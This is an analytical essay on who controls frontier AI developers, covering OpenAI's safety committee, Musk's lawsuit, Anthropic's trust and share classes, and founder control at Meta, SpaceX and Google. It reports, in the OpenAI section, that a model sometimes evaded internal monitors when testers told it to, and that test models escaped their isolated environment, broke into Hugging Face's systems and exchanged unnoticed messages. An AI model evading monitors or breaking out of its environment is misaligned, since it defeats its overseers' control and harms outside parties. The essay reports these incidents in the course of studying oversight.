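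The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *Not For Private Gain* objects that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before it had updated the framework, and so chose the safeguards as it went along. OpenAI did adopt substantial safeguards, including stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. But a standard that a company writes while waiting to release a product is more exposed to commercial pressure than one it wrote a year earlier.

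OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch reports that Astra broke security rules less often than its predecessor in tests, but was also harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The committee exists to decide questions like whether to release such a model. The overview does not mention the committee, so the committee may have insisted on the extra testing, or management may have done everything itself.

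The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that management had not pushed back. As far as anyone knows, OpenAI's board did less than this before 2023. However, Kolter did not give the length or cost of the delays, and because management cooperated, nobody has seen what happens if the chief executive refuses.

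A power over releases can also come too late, because models can do harm while they are still being tested. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI's staff had noticed the models exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood what this meant. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the messages. After the incident, OpenAI gave the committee oversight of the investigation.

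Under a separate state law, California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with this law and similar European rules. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework, partly because it mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. If so, the state may be unable to fine OpenAI for abandoning those practices, and a $1 million fine would be very small for a company worth $852 billion.

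### How independent are the overseers?

After Christiano joined, the Foundation had 11 directors, nine of whom also made up the company's board. The Foundation's power to remove the company's directors is therefore held largely by those same directors. They are also directors of both parties to the contract that gives the committee its approval right.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. It has a point, since the directors in 2023 knew too little about the company they controlled. But Kolter receives the company's board papers and attends its meetings as an observer, without a vote or a director's duties to stockholders, and the others could presumably do the same.

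According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten directors before Christiano joined had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run the banks Nubank and BNY, both OpenAI customers. These ties give the directors reasons to stay on good terms with management, though not all of them favour releasing models quickly, since a bank might suffer more from an unsafe model than from a late one. The company's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent.

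Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, until 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and later worked on testing AI models for the US government. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that, around the time he became a director, he said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The OpenAI Foundation made him a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer of the company's board. The committee had four members in late 2025, so if nobody has left, it now has five, three of whom still sit on the company's board.

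His appointment fits Delaware's version of clause 14, which calls for two directors who serve only on the Foundation's board. California's version calls for one "current" director, besides Kolter, to serve only there. Read literally, this means someone already on the Foundation's board in October 2025 should have left the company's board. A newcomer who never sat on the company's board probably serves the clause's purpose better, but his appointment did not reduce the number of existing directors who sit on both boards.

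The Foundation also has few staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had no chief executive that September. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff assigned to oversee the company. Taylor testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". A lawyer at one of OpenAI's operating subsidiaries signed the memorandum with California on the nonprofit's behalf.

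Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreements protect the mission better than OpenAI's first plan would have. But she doubts that directors who sit on both boards can ignore the money, and told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays weakens that claim, at least on safety.

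Fried and Reiter also worry that the Foundation's directors could do too much. They believe the directors harmed both investors and the mission in 2023, and could do so again because OpenAI's investors still cannot dismiss them. This seems less likely under the new structure, where the greater danger seems to be that directors will do too little. Directors with business ties to the company have little reason to wreck it, and those who are worried about a model can ask for a delay instead of firing the chief executive.

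### Musk's lawsuit and who can enforce the mission

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of "stealing a charity". His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyers answered that it had never made a binding promise to remain purely nonprofit, and that advanced AI cost more than donations could cover.

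The law allowed Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021, August 2022 and, for a third claim, November 2021. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. (His company xAI has a separate appeal there, over trade secrets.)

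The restructuring therefore stands, but the court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The case suggests that donors are poorly placed to enforce a charity's mission when the charity changes gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, took more and more money from Microsoft, and removed the profit caps in 2025. A donor who sued at the first step would have had little harm to show, but waiting for the pattern to become clear risked missing the deadline. Few donors could afford such a case. Musk could, but he owned a rival AI company that stood to gain if he won.

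Most of humanity, then, depends on the two attorneys general for enforcement. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring only on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed all material facts, and reserved the right to act if it had not.

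## Who controls Anthropic since it went public?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which exists to protect Anthropic's mission, elects a majority of the board and has no financial stake in the company. But since Anthropic listed in November 2026, its seven co-founders have controlled nearly all stockholder votes on other matters. Mowshowitz reads the listing documents as letting the co-founders overrule the trust if the employees agree.

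### The trust that Anthropic set up in 2023

Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as the children of a family. The LTBT is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a goal. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an article by people who helped design the trust, describes five trustees who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

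The trust's power grew in stages. At first it elected one of Anthropic's five directors, and this number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

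In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it expected the trustees to leave daily decisions and ordinary commercial strategy alone and concentrate on extreme events, for example by making sure that executives had good reason to test future models for catastrophic risks even if a rival released a model first. The listing documents keep this division by giving the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), so the trustees work mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit points out, but a board with a majority of directors chosen by the trust could.

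The designers also wanted a check on the trustees, so they let a supermajority of stockholders overrule them. The required supermajority was to grow over time, so the arrangement would be easy to undo at first and harder as AI became more powerful. The designers called the trust "a kind of modest experiment".

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that he said no. One reason to believe him is that the stockholders had power over the trust, so they could have removed reckless trustees without a staff revolt. But that power also makes it doubtful that the trust could have protected the mission from the stockholders.

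### Early doubts about the trust's power

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, and no public information showed that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

A companion post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, quotes the company's charter, which gave stockholders two ways to approve a change affecting the trust's position. One required separate approval from the founders, from half of the earliest preferred shares, and from 75% of the votes of the other voting preferred shares. The other required 85% of all votes, excluding the trust's own. The post does not establish whether these were the rules Anthropic had been describing or whether the agreement that governs the trust contained different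 ones.

Anthropic later amended the charter, and loops examined the version in force in October 2026. That version let stockholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. Any power to end the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement. Anthropic had published neither that agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust could choose.

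Earlier charters also required approval for some decisions, listed in a confidential agreement, from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by preferred investors. A trust majority of three directors out of five (60%) or four out of seven (57%) could therefore not have made those decisions alone. Anthropic had dropped this rule by October 2026.

The trust was also slow to use the power it had. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston notes that its directors first made up a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him by early October. That left three trust directors (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell) alongside Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Yasmin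 Razavi, whom the preferred investors had elected.

The charter gave the chief executive an extra vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could not have used it to save his own job, but he would not have needed it, because a motion to dismiss him would have failed in a 3–3 tie. So in the years before the listing, the trust had a working majority for at most about seven weeks, and it lost that majority because the trustees left a seat empty.

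### The five classes of shares

Anthropic's first draft listing documents, filed confidentially in June 2026, gave the founders no special share. A later draft added one, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The table shows the result, as Anthropic described it shortly before the listing.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
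| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | One vote per share on general matters, 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |

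The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. The founders' share normally decides who fills the other three, and it also decides matters such as stockholder proposals. The company warned buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

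### How many votes the founders have

The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares Anthropic issues. If the founders also own a fraction *f* of the Class A shares, their combined share of the vote is

$$V = 0.501 + 0.499 \times f$$

Each founder owned about 3.2% of Class A after the listing, according to Financial Express, so the seven together owned about 22%. Their own shares add about 1.6 percentage points per founder, or 11 in all, bringing the total to about 61%.

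The founders' financial stake is much smaller than either figure, because much of Anthropic's stock has no vote. At the offer price, their shares were worth about $140 billion, or roughly 9% of the company's total value of about $1.5 trillion.

They do not even need to agree. The company that holds the Class F share follows the majority of its members, so any four founders can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes. Those four would own about 5% of Anthropic's value between them and could outvote everyone else, including the other three founders. (Benjamin Mann, whom people often call a co-founder, is not a member.)

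Donating equity barely reduces this control. If the founders carry out their pledge to donate 80% of their equity, *f* falls to about 4.5% and their share of the vote to about 52%, while their stake in the company's value falls below 2%. They may also keep the votes on some of the shares they donate. Dario Amodei already holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving).

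Like the manager in the perk example, each founder would have little financial reason after the donations to put the other owners' money ahead of personal aims. This would help outsiders if the founders value caution. If they mainly want to be the people who build the most powerful AI, outsiders would bear more of the risk, and the other stockholders would have no vote to stop them.

If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share splits its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. For example, suppose one founder has left the group and the other six split three to three over a merger. If 60% of the Class A votes favour it, then 60% of the Class F votes do too, and the merger gets 60% of the total. The founders' special share then has no effect, and the public investors decide. Legal 500 praises this rule for answering a question that investors' advisers were bound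 to ask. The rule also gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements in private, since the investors they wanted to keep out will decide any matter on which they deadlock.

### Who can overrule the trust

Under the ordinary rules, only the trust can remove the directors it elects, and the founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections. The founders also can't rewrite the charter on their own. Under Delaware law, the board must propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and a class of shares gets its own vote on a change that would take away its special rights. Four trust directors could refuse to propose the amendment, or the trust could vote it down.

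The important exception is that, according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can override the trust by acting together. The employees' Class E shares seem to exist for questions of this kind. Popular AI says they carry votes on specified protections rather than on the company's general business. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot overrule the trust alone, and the outcome of a serious dispute between the founders and the trust would depend on the employees.

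Under these rules, a crisis like OpenAI's could begin with the trust's four directors dismissing Dario Amodei because they decided he had misled them about a model. If the other founders wanted him back, they couldn't remove the four directors with their ordinary votes, but they could ask the employees to join them in overruling the trust. At OpenAI, the staff had to threaten to destroy the company before the board gave in. Anthropic's staff could get the same result by voting, which would do less damage to the company and would therefore be easier to attempt.

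The employees would have a financial stake in that vote, because most of their wealth is in Anthropic's shares and a long fight over the chief executive would put some of it at risk. Class E also gives them a formal vote in addition to the informal power they already had as superstakeholders. But many of them joined because they worry about AI, and some will soon be rich enough to vote as they please. The trust could win the vote if it convinced them that a model was dangerous. To do so, it would need good evidence and some credibility with the staff, and the OpenAI directors had little of either.

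A large required majority would give the founders a veto over ending the trust. If a rule required 85% of the general vote, as one part of the older charter did, the founders would need 24 points beyond their own 61%, or about three-fifths of the Class A votes held by others. Everyone else together has less than 39%, so without the founders they would fall far short of 85%.

Under the same rule, the founders' 22% of Class A would still be enough to block an 85% vote once the Class F share was gone, but only until they had sold or given away about a third of their shares. After that, ending the trust would require nearly all investors to agree, and many of them never vote. A small minority could then keep the trust in place by voting against ending it or by not voting.

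### What remains of Fried and Reiter's argument

In May 2026, Fried and Reiter judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, mainly because a supermajority of investors could end the trust (Fortune, 2026). They were assessing the structure Anthropic had before it added the founders' share.

Their description of mission guardians as agents without principals still fits the trustees in the normal course of business, but their reason for preferring Anthropic fits less well. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and staff can still stop a reckless trust, but they also run the company that the trust is supposed to oversee. Even an outside investor with billions of dollars in Anthropic has to depend on these insiders to act.

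They probably would if the trust threatened to wreck the company, because their own fortunes depend on it too. Investors have less protection if the founders themselves make an expensive decision in the name of the mission. In Fried and Reiter's terms, Anthropic now has a second group of guardians, and its investors cannot dismiss them either. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company warned buyers that the interests of the trust, the founders' company and individual founders may all differ from theirs.

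### When the founders leave

The Class F share has no expiry date. According to Lichtenberg, it disappears only after the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Each founder still in the group has one vote, Financial Express reports, so control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With three founders left, any two could direct 50.1% of the vote. If those three included Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings could together decide every general vote.

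After the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that companies once used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, and that most large American companies now elect every director each year. Anthropic would be hard to take over in any case. A buyer who controlled every Class A vote could fill only the three seats the trust does not choose, and might need three annual meetings to do so.

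The trust would then become much more important, because it would keep its power over the board and no other holder would have a guaranteed majority of the general vote. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The company has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who does not care about the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but this is a weak safeguard because the law does little to enforce a PBC's purpose.

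### The board and its committees

Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, normally requires independent directors to oversee the choice of board candidates. It exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder has most of the power to elect directors, and Anthropic qualifies because of its independent trust. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating committee. The trust's power to elect directors therefore allows a senior executive to help choose the people who supervise executives.

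The practical effect may be small, because the founders already decide who fills three of the seats and the trust can ignore the committee when it fills the other four. The effect would be larger if the trustees came to rely on the committee for candidates, which part-time trustees could easily do.

The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell at the time of the October 2026 filing. The trust put both of them on the board, so the founders cannot remove them by an ordinary vote. This gives the committee some independence from management, but neither member is an AI researcher. Narasimhan's experience running a drug company prepares him well to ask whether a dangerous product was tested properly, but is little help in recognizing that an AI model was given the wrong test.

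Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the trust, which he says looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. In October 2026 it had four trustees and one vacancy:

| Trustee | Background |
|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, formerly of the charity evaluator GiveWell |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
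| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security |

Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. These four trustees cover the last three subjects well, but none made their name in AI safety. This matters because the trustees must judge whether directors are overseeing safety well, as well as choose sensible ones. The directors are not safety specialists either, so both groups must depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something is wrong.

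### Whether founder control protects the mission

Anthropic told investors that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times. They have worked together since they left OpenAI. The structure spreads power among them instead of giving it all to the chief executive, and makes an unwanted merger or takeover harder. Hart and Zingales list extra votes for founders among the defences against amoral drift.

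Founders of technology companies often ask for such shares, and investors have not suffered much from it on average. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The difference is probably due more to which companies get such terms than to the terms themselves, because founders have more power to insist on keeping control when many investors want to own their company.

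Buyers of Anthropic's stock at least knew how the company was controlled. Legal 500 contrasts it with Cloudflare, an internet services firm whose founders tried to strengthen their control seven years after it listed and ended up in court. It argues that a company should settle control before selling shares to the public, and that the price will reflect it. Any discount on Anthropic's shares was not obvious, since they sold for $83, above the $70 to $78 the company expected in mid-November. Investors might have paid even more for shares that could win a vote, but nobody can observe that price.

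The argument that the Class F share protects the mission is harder to assess. The trust could already elect a majority of the board, so Anthropic did not need the share to stop investors from taking control of it. The share mainly adds control of the other three seats and of stockholder votes, such as a vote on selling the company, where investors might accept a high price at the mission's expense. It protects the mission from the founders only if the trust or the staff are willing to oppose them, which neither has yet had to do.

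## What checks remain where a founder or parent company holds control?

At Meta and SpaceX, no trust or nonprofit chooses any of the directors, and one person can outvote all the other shareholders combined. A controlling shareholder with a large stake has more reason than small shareholders to watch the managers, and has enough votes to dismiss them. This helps less when the controller is also the chief executive, because nobody else can dismiss the manager who most needs watching.

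A controller can also take private benefits of control, meaning anything of value that they get from the company and do not share with its other owners. These benefits can include fame, influence and money. Suppose one person controls two companies, owning 20% of the first and 60% of the second, and has the first overpay the second by 100. They lose 20 on the first holding and gain 60 on the second, for a net gain of 40. In general, a controller profits by moving money to the company in which they own the larger share.

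The other shareholders can only sell or sue. Selling leaves the controller in place and passes the problem to the buyer. If enough people sell, the share price falls and raising new money becomes more expensive, but this matters only if the company needs to raise money.

Keeping control does not take much ownership. If the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with a share *s* of the company has a majority when

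$$10s > 1 - s$$

which means any stake above one-eleventh, or about 9%. Non-voting shares remove even this minimum, because the company can sell any number of them without changing who wins a vote.

Research on ordinary companies suggests that a gap between votes and ownership hurts outside shareholders. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) found that as the gap widens, chief executives receive more pay, and acquisitions and capital spending create less value for those shareholders. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that companies with unequal votes start out more valuable than similar companies with equal votes, but lose this advantage about six to nine years after listing. Jay Ritter's figures for technology companies are more favourable, but they cover only the first three years. Lichtenberg reports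 that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, so these problems now affect more investors.

Meta listed in 2012 and Google in 2004, so both are well past the age at which the average advantage disappears. But they are also among the most valuable companies in the world, so the average is a poor guide to any one founder.

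### Shareholder votes at Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owned 13.4% of the company and held 60.6% of the votes in October 2026, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares*. He can elect the whole board by himself. At the annual meeting in May 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. The blogger corpgov, in *Meta AGM Results*, estimated how each would have done without Zuckerberg's votes.

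| Proposal | Reported support | Estimate without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on executive pay every year | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Give every share one vote | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Oversee the use of data in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Link executive pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first two proposals, but the other three would have failed even without his votes. Meta's other shareholders want more power over the company, but most of them don't want to use it to supervise AI. The same seems to be true elsewhere. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026. A proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet, Google's parent, responsible for overseeing AI got 3.7%. Giving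 all Meta shares equal votes would make Zuckerberg easier to remove but probably wouldn't make the company more careful about AI.

### The fight over non-voting shares

In late 2025, Meta's board and management concluded that the company would need outside money to pay for AI. Selling ordinary shares would have diluted Zuckerberg's control, but only slowly. By the October 2026 figures, Meta could have issued almost 1.2 billion more voting shares, nearly half as many as it already had, before he lost his majority. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, estimates that this could have raised about $700 billion. Zuckerberg still told a committee of three directors that he would not support a large share sale that reduced his voting power.

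*Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta's committee met 33 times over eight months. In August, Zuckerberg asked for 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, which the committee called "excessive". The committee wanted his extra votes to expire if he died, left or sold most of his stake, but he refused. By September the three directors were discussing whether to resign. Zuckerberg then told directors at a dinner that he was about to put his California home up for sale, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*. California voters were due to consider a wealth tax that could have cost him billions.

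Under the compromise, every shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his at once, worth about $23.8 billion. He could sell the rest only alongside an equal number of voting shares. The Straits Times' *Meta offers Zuckerberg new shares to keep him in California* reports that these limits would lapse over eight years if he kept leading the company. He also promised to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for those eight years.

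If he sold all his Class C shares and Meta issued no others, he would own 6.7% of the company and still have about 61% of the votes. Each dollar Meta wasted would then cost him about 7 cents instead of 13. As in the perk example, a project he wanted for its own sake could be about twice as wasteful before he had a financial reason to drop it.

The committee negotiated Zuckerberg down from 20 shares to one, and he got no pay package. But it could not make his control expire, and the only shareholder approval the plan needed came from his own holding companies. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) records that they approved it in writing on 20 October, with 56.1% of the votes and without a meeting.

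### What the Delaware courts can stop

Shareholders sued a week later. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee and that its members were not independent of him, according to Dina (2026), *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. One committee member, Tony Xu, had disclosed a friendship with Zuckerberg. Shareholders eventually filed ten lawsuits, with the pension funds CalSTRS of California and PFA of Denmark among the lead plaintiffs. In a filing dated 18 November 2026, Meta promised not to issue the shares until the court had heard the case, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. The trial is due to begin on 19 April 2027. CNA's *Meta pauses Class C share issuance amid shareholder lawsuit* reports that the delay also holds up a planned $60 billion share sale.

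Meta had dropped a similar plan in 2017, shortly before Zuckerberg was due to testify about it. So lawsuits have twice held up plans that shareholders could not have voted down, both times before a court had ruled on whether the plan was lawful.

The plaintiffs' chances depend partly on the case about Cloudflare, whose founders were close to losing their majority. Since 2025, Delaware law has protected a deal that favours a controller if a committee of disinterested directors approves it in good faith and without gross negligence. Cloudflare's committee met 18 times and kept hundreds of pages of minutes. But National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* recounts that its members also used disappearing messages, and that one chat group was titled with a bus emoji, which the judge took to mean that everyone had to get on the bus. He temporarily blocked the plan because the committee had probably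 not acted in good faith.

Meta's committee looks harder to challenge, since it rejected Zuckerberg's first terms and considered resigning. But a trial could reveal messages that the company's filing omits. The legal test may also change. *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control* (Rutz, 2026) reports that in November a judge cleared Cloudflare to ask Delaware's highest court whether the longstanding standard of good faith still applies.

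These cases protect shareholders from the controller but do much less for anyone else. James McRitchie, a Meta investor, argued that most shareholders own shares across the economy, so Meta's directors should not raise its profit in ways that damage the wider economy and therefore shareholders' other investments. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2024. *Some Preliminary Thoughts About VC Laster's New Delaware Chancery Court Opinion* (Bainbridge, 2024) explains that the judge held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that one company. An investor who loses more on other holdings from an AI accident than they gain from the developer's shares therefore has no claim under McRitchie's theory.

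A lawsuit after the harm can recover money, but the controller may not be the one who pays. Meta's directors, including Zuckerberg, settled a case about repeated privacy violations for $190 million; the plaintiffs had sought roughly $8 billion. The directors' insurance was to cover the payment, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The settlement also required stronger privacy oversight and whistleblower protection, which may have been worth more than the money.

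### SpaceX and xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public purpose and is similar to Delaware's PBC. CNBC found that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. In 2025, Fan and Nguyen still grouped xAI with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose structures grew out of concern about AI safety. xAI merged with Musk's social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX absorbed both in February 2026, making xAI one division of a much larger business.

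SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering in June 2026. Before the offering, Musk held about 42% of the equity and 85.1% of the votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of the ten-vote shares can remove him as chief executive, chair or director, and he controls those shares. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can't be removed unless he votes for it.

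Shareholders have a harder time suing SpaceX than Meta. SpaceX sends securities claims to arbitration, and under Texas rules, shareholders need a stake worth tens of billions of dollars to sue on the company's behalf, as National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026) explains. SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package, which was later restored on appeal. A founder who can reincorporate the company in another state has some choice over which courts can restrain him.

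Musk's companies also deal with each other. SpaceX bought about $131 million of Tesla's Cybertrucks in 2025, perhaps 6% of the model's sales that year. Musk's shareholdings alone don't show which company he would rather favour. He owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla, so his combined holdings would lose value if SpaceX overpaid. But his newer Tesla pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, rewards him for Tesla's growth, so he could still benefit from the sales.

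The mergers raise the same problem with much more money involved. Musk controlled both companies when SpaceX absorbed xAI, and overpaying for xAI would have shifted value from SpaceX's other shareholders to xAI's. *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) reports that by October 2026 he was also in talks to merge SpaceX with Tesla. Computing capacity is another source of conflict, since xAI cannot use any that SpaceX rents to Anthropic.

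SpaceX's charter mainly permits such conflicts, allowing Musk to run competing businesses and keep for himself opportunities that come to SpaceX. In EIN Presswire's *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that investors who think Musk is the best person to make SpaceX valuable should still worry about how he will divide that value. They also note that he is 54, that his control has no expiry date, and that the prospectus does not identify who would inherit it.

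Investors bought the shares anyway. The price rose from $135 to a peak of about $226 within days. By 23 June it had fallen more than 20%, which the National Law Review attributes partly to governance, but at near $180 it was still above $135. A company that can sell stock on these terms has little financial reason to offer better ones to investors.

### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

A parent company can control an AI developer more completely than a founder can, because a wholly owned developer has no outside shareholders to object. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Its leaders came to believe that no single company should control the technology they were trying to build, and negotiated for years for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would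 review DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind.

DeepMind had little bargaining power because its founders had already sold the company and it depended on Google for money and computing. In 2019 its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Anthropic's founders wrote a trust into the company's structure before it raised most of its money, when founders seem to have much more bargaining power.

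Google now decides on releases internally. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns councils within the company to approve its response when a model nears a dangerous level of capability. Hassabis answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Pichai answers to a board that the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect with their 52.9% of the votes. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a proposal to give all shares equal votes got 31% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that it would have got 96% without the shares that carry ten votes each.

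Ownership by a parent company may weaken one financial pressure on staff to avoid delaying models. Google DeepMind's employees receive Alphabet shares, whose value also depends on advertising and much else, so a delay should cost them less than it would cost staff at OpenAI or Anthropic.

Microsoft develops its own models through a division called Microsoft AI, led by another DeepMind co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman. Microsoft has one class of stock and no controlling shareholder, so its investors could in principle replace the board. For several years, though, its contract with OpenAI restricted it more than its investors did, and until October 2025 that contract kept it from pursuing human-level AI independently.

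### Whether control pays for caution

The best argument for control by a founder or parent company is that it allows patience. A founder who cannot be fired can delay a model, accept a bad quarter and ignore complaints, and a rich parent can cover the losses. Google did something like this with LaMDA, a chatbot it had by 2021 but did not release to the public, partly out of concern for its reputation. Google stopped waiting after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and brought out a rival within months.

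DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had even fewer people to satisfy. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed it from 2023 through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and said in 2024 that he was worried about a shortage of chips, not money. He used this freedom mostly for research and for publishing models that anyone can download. This helps other developers, but DeepSeek cannot recall a published model if it proves dangerous. In 2025, American government testers found it much easier to get DeepSeek's models to comply with harmful requests than American ones.

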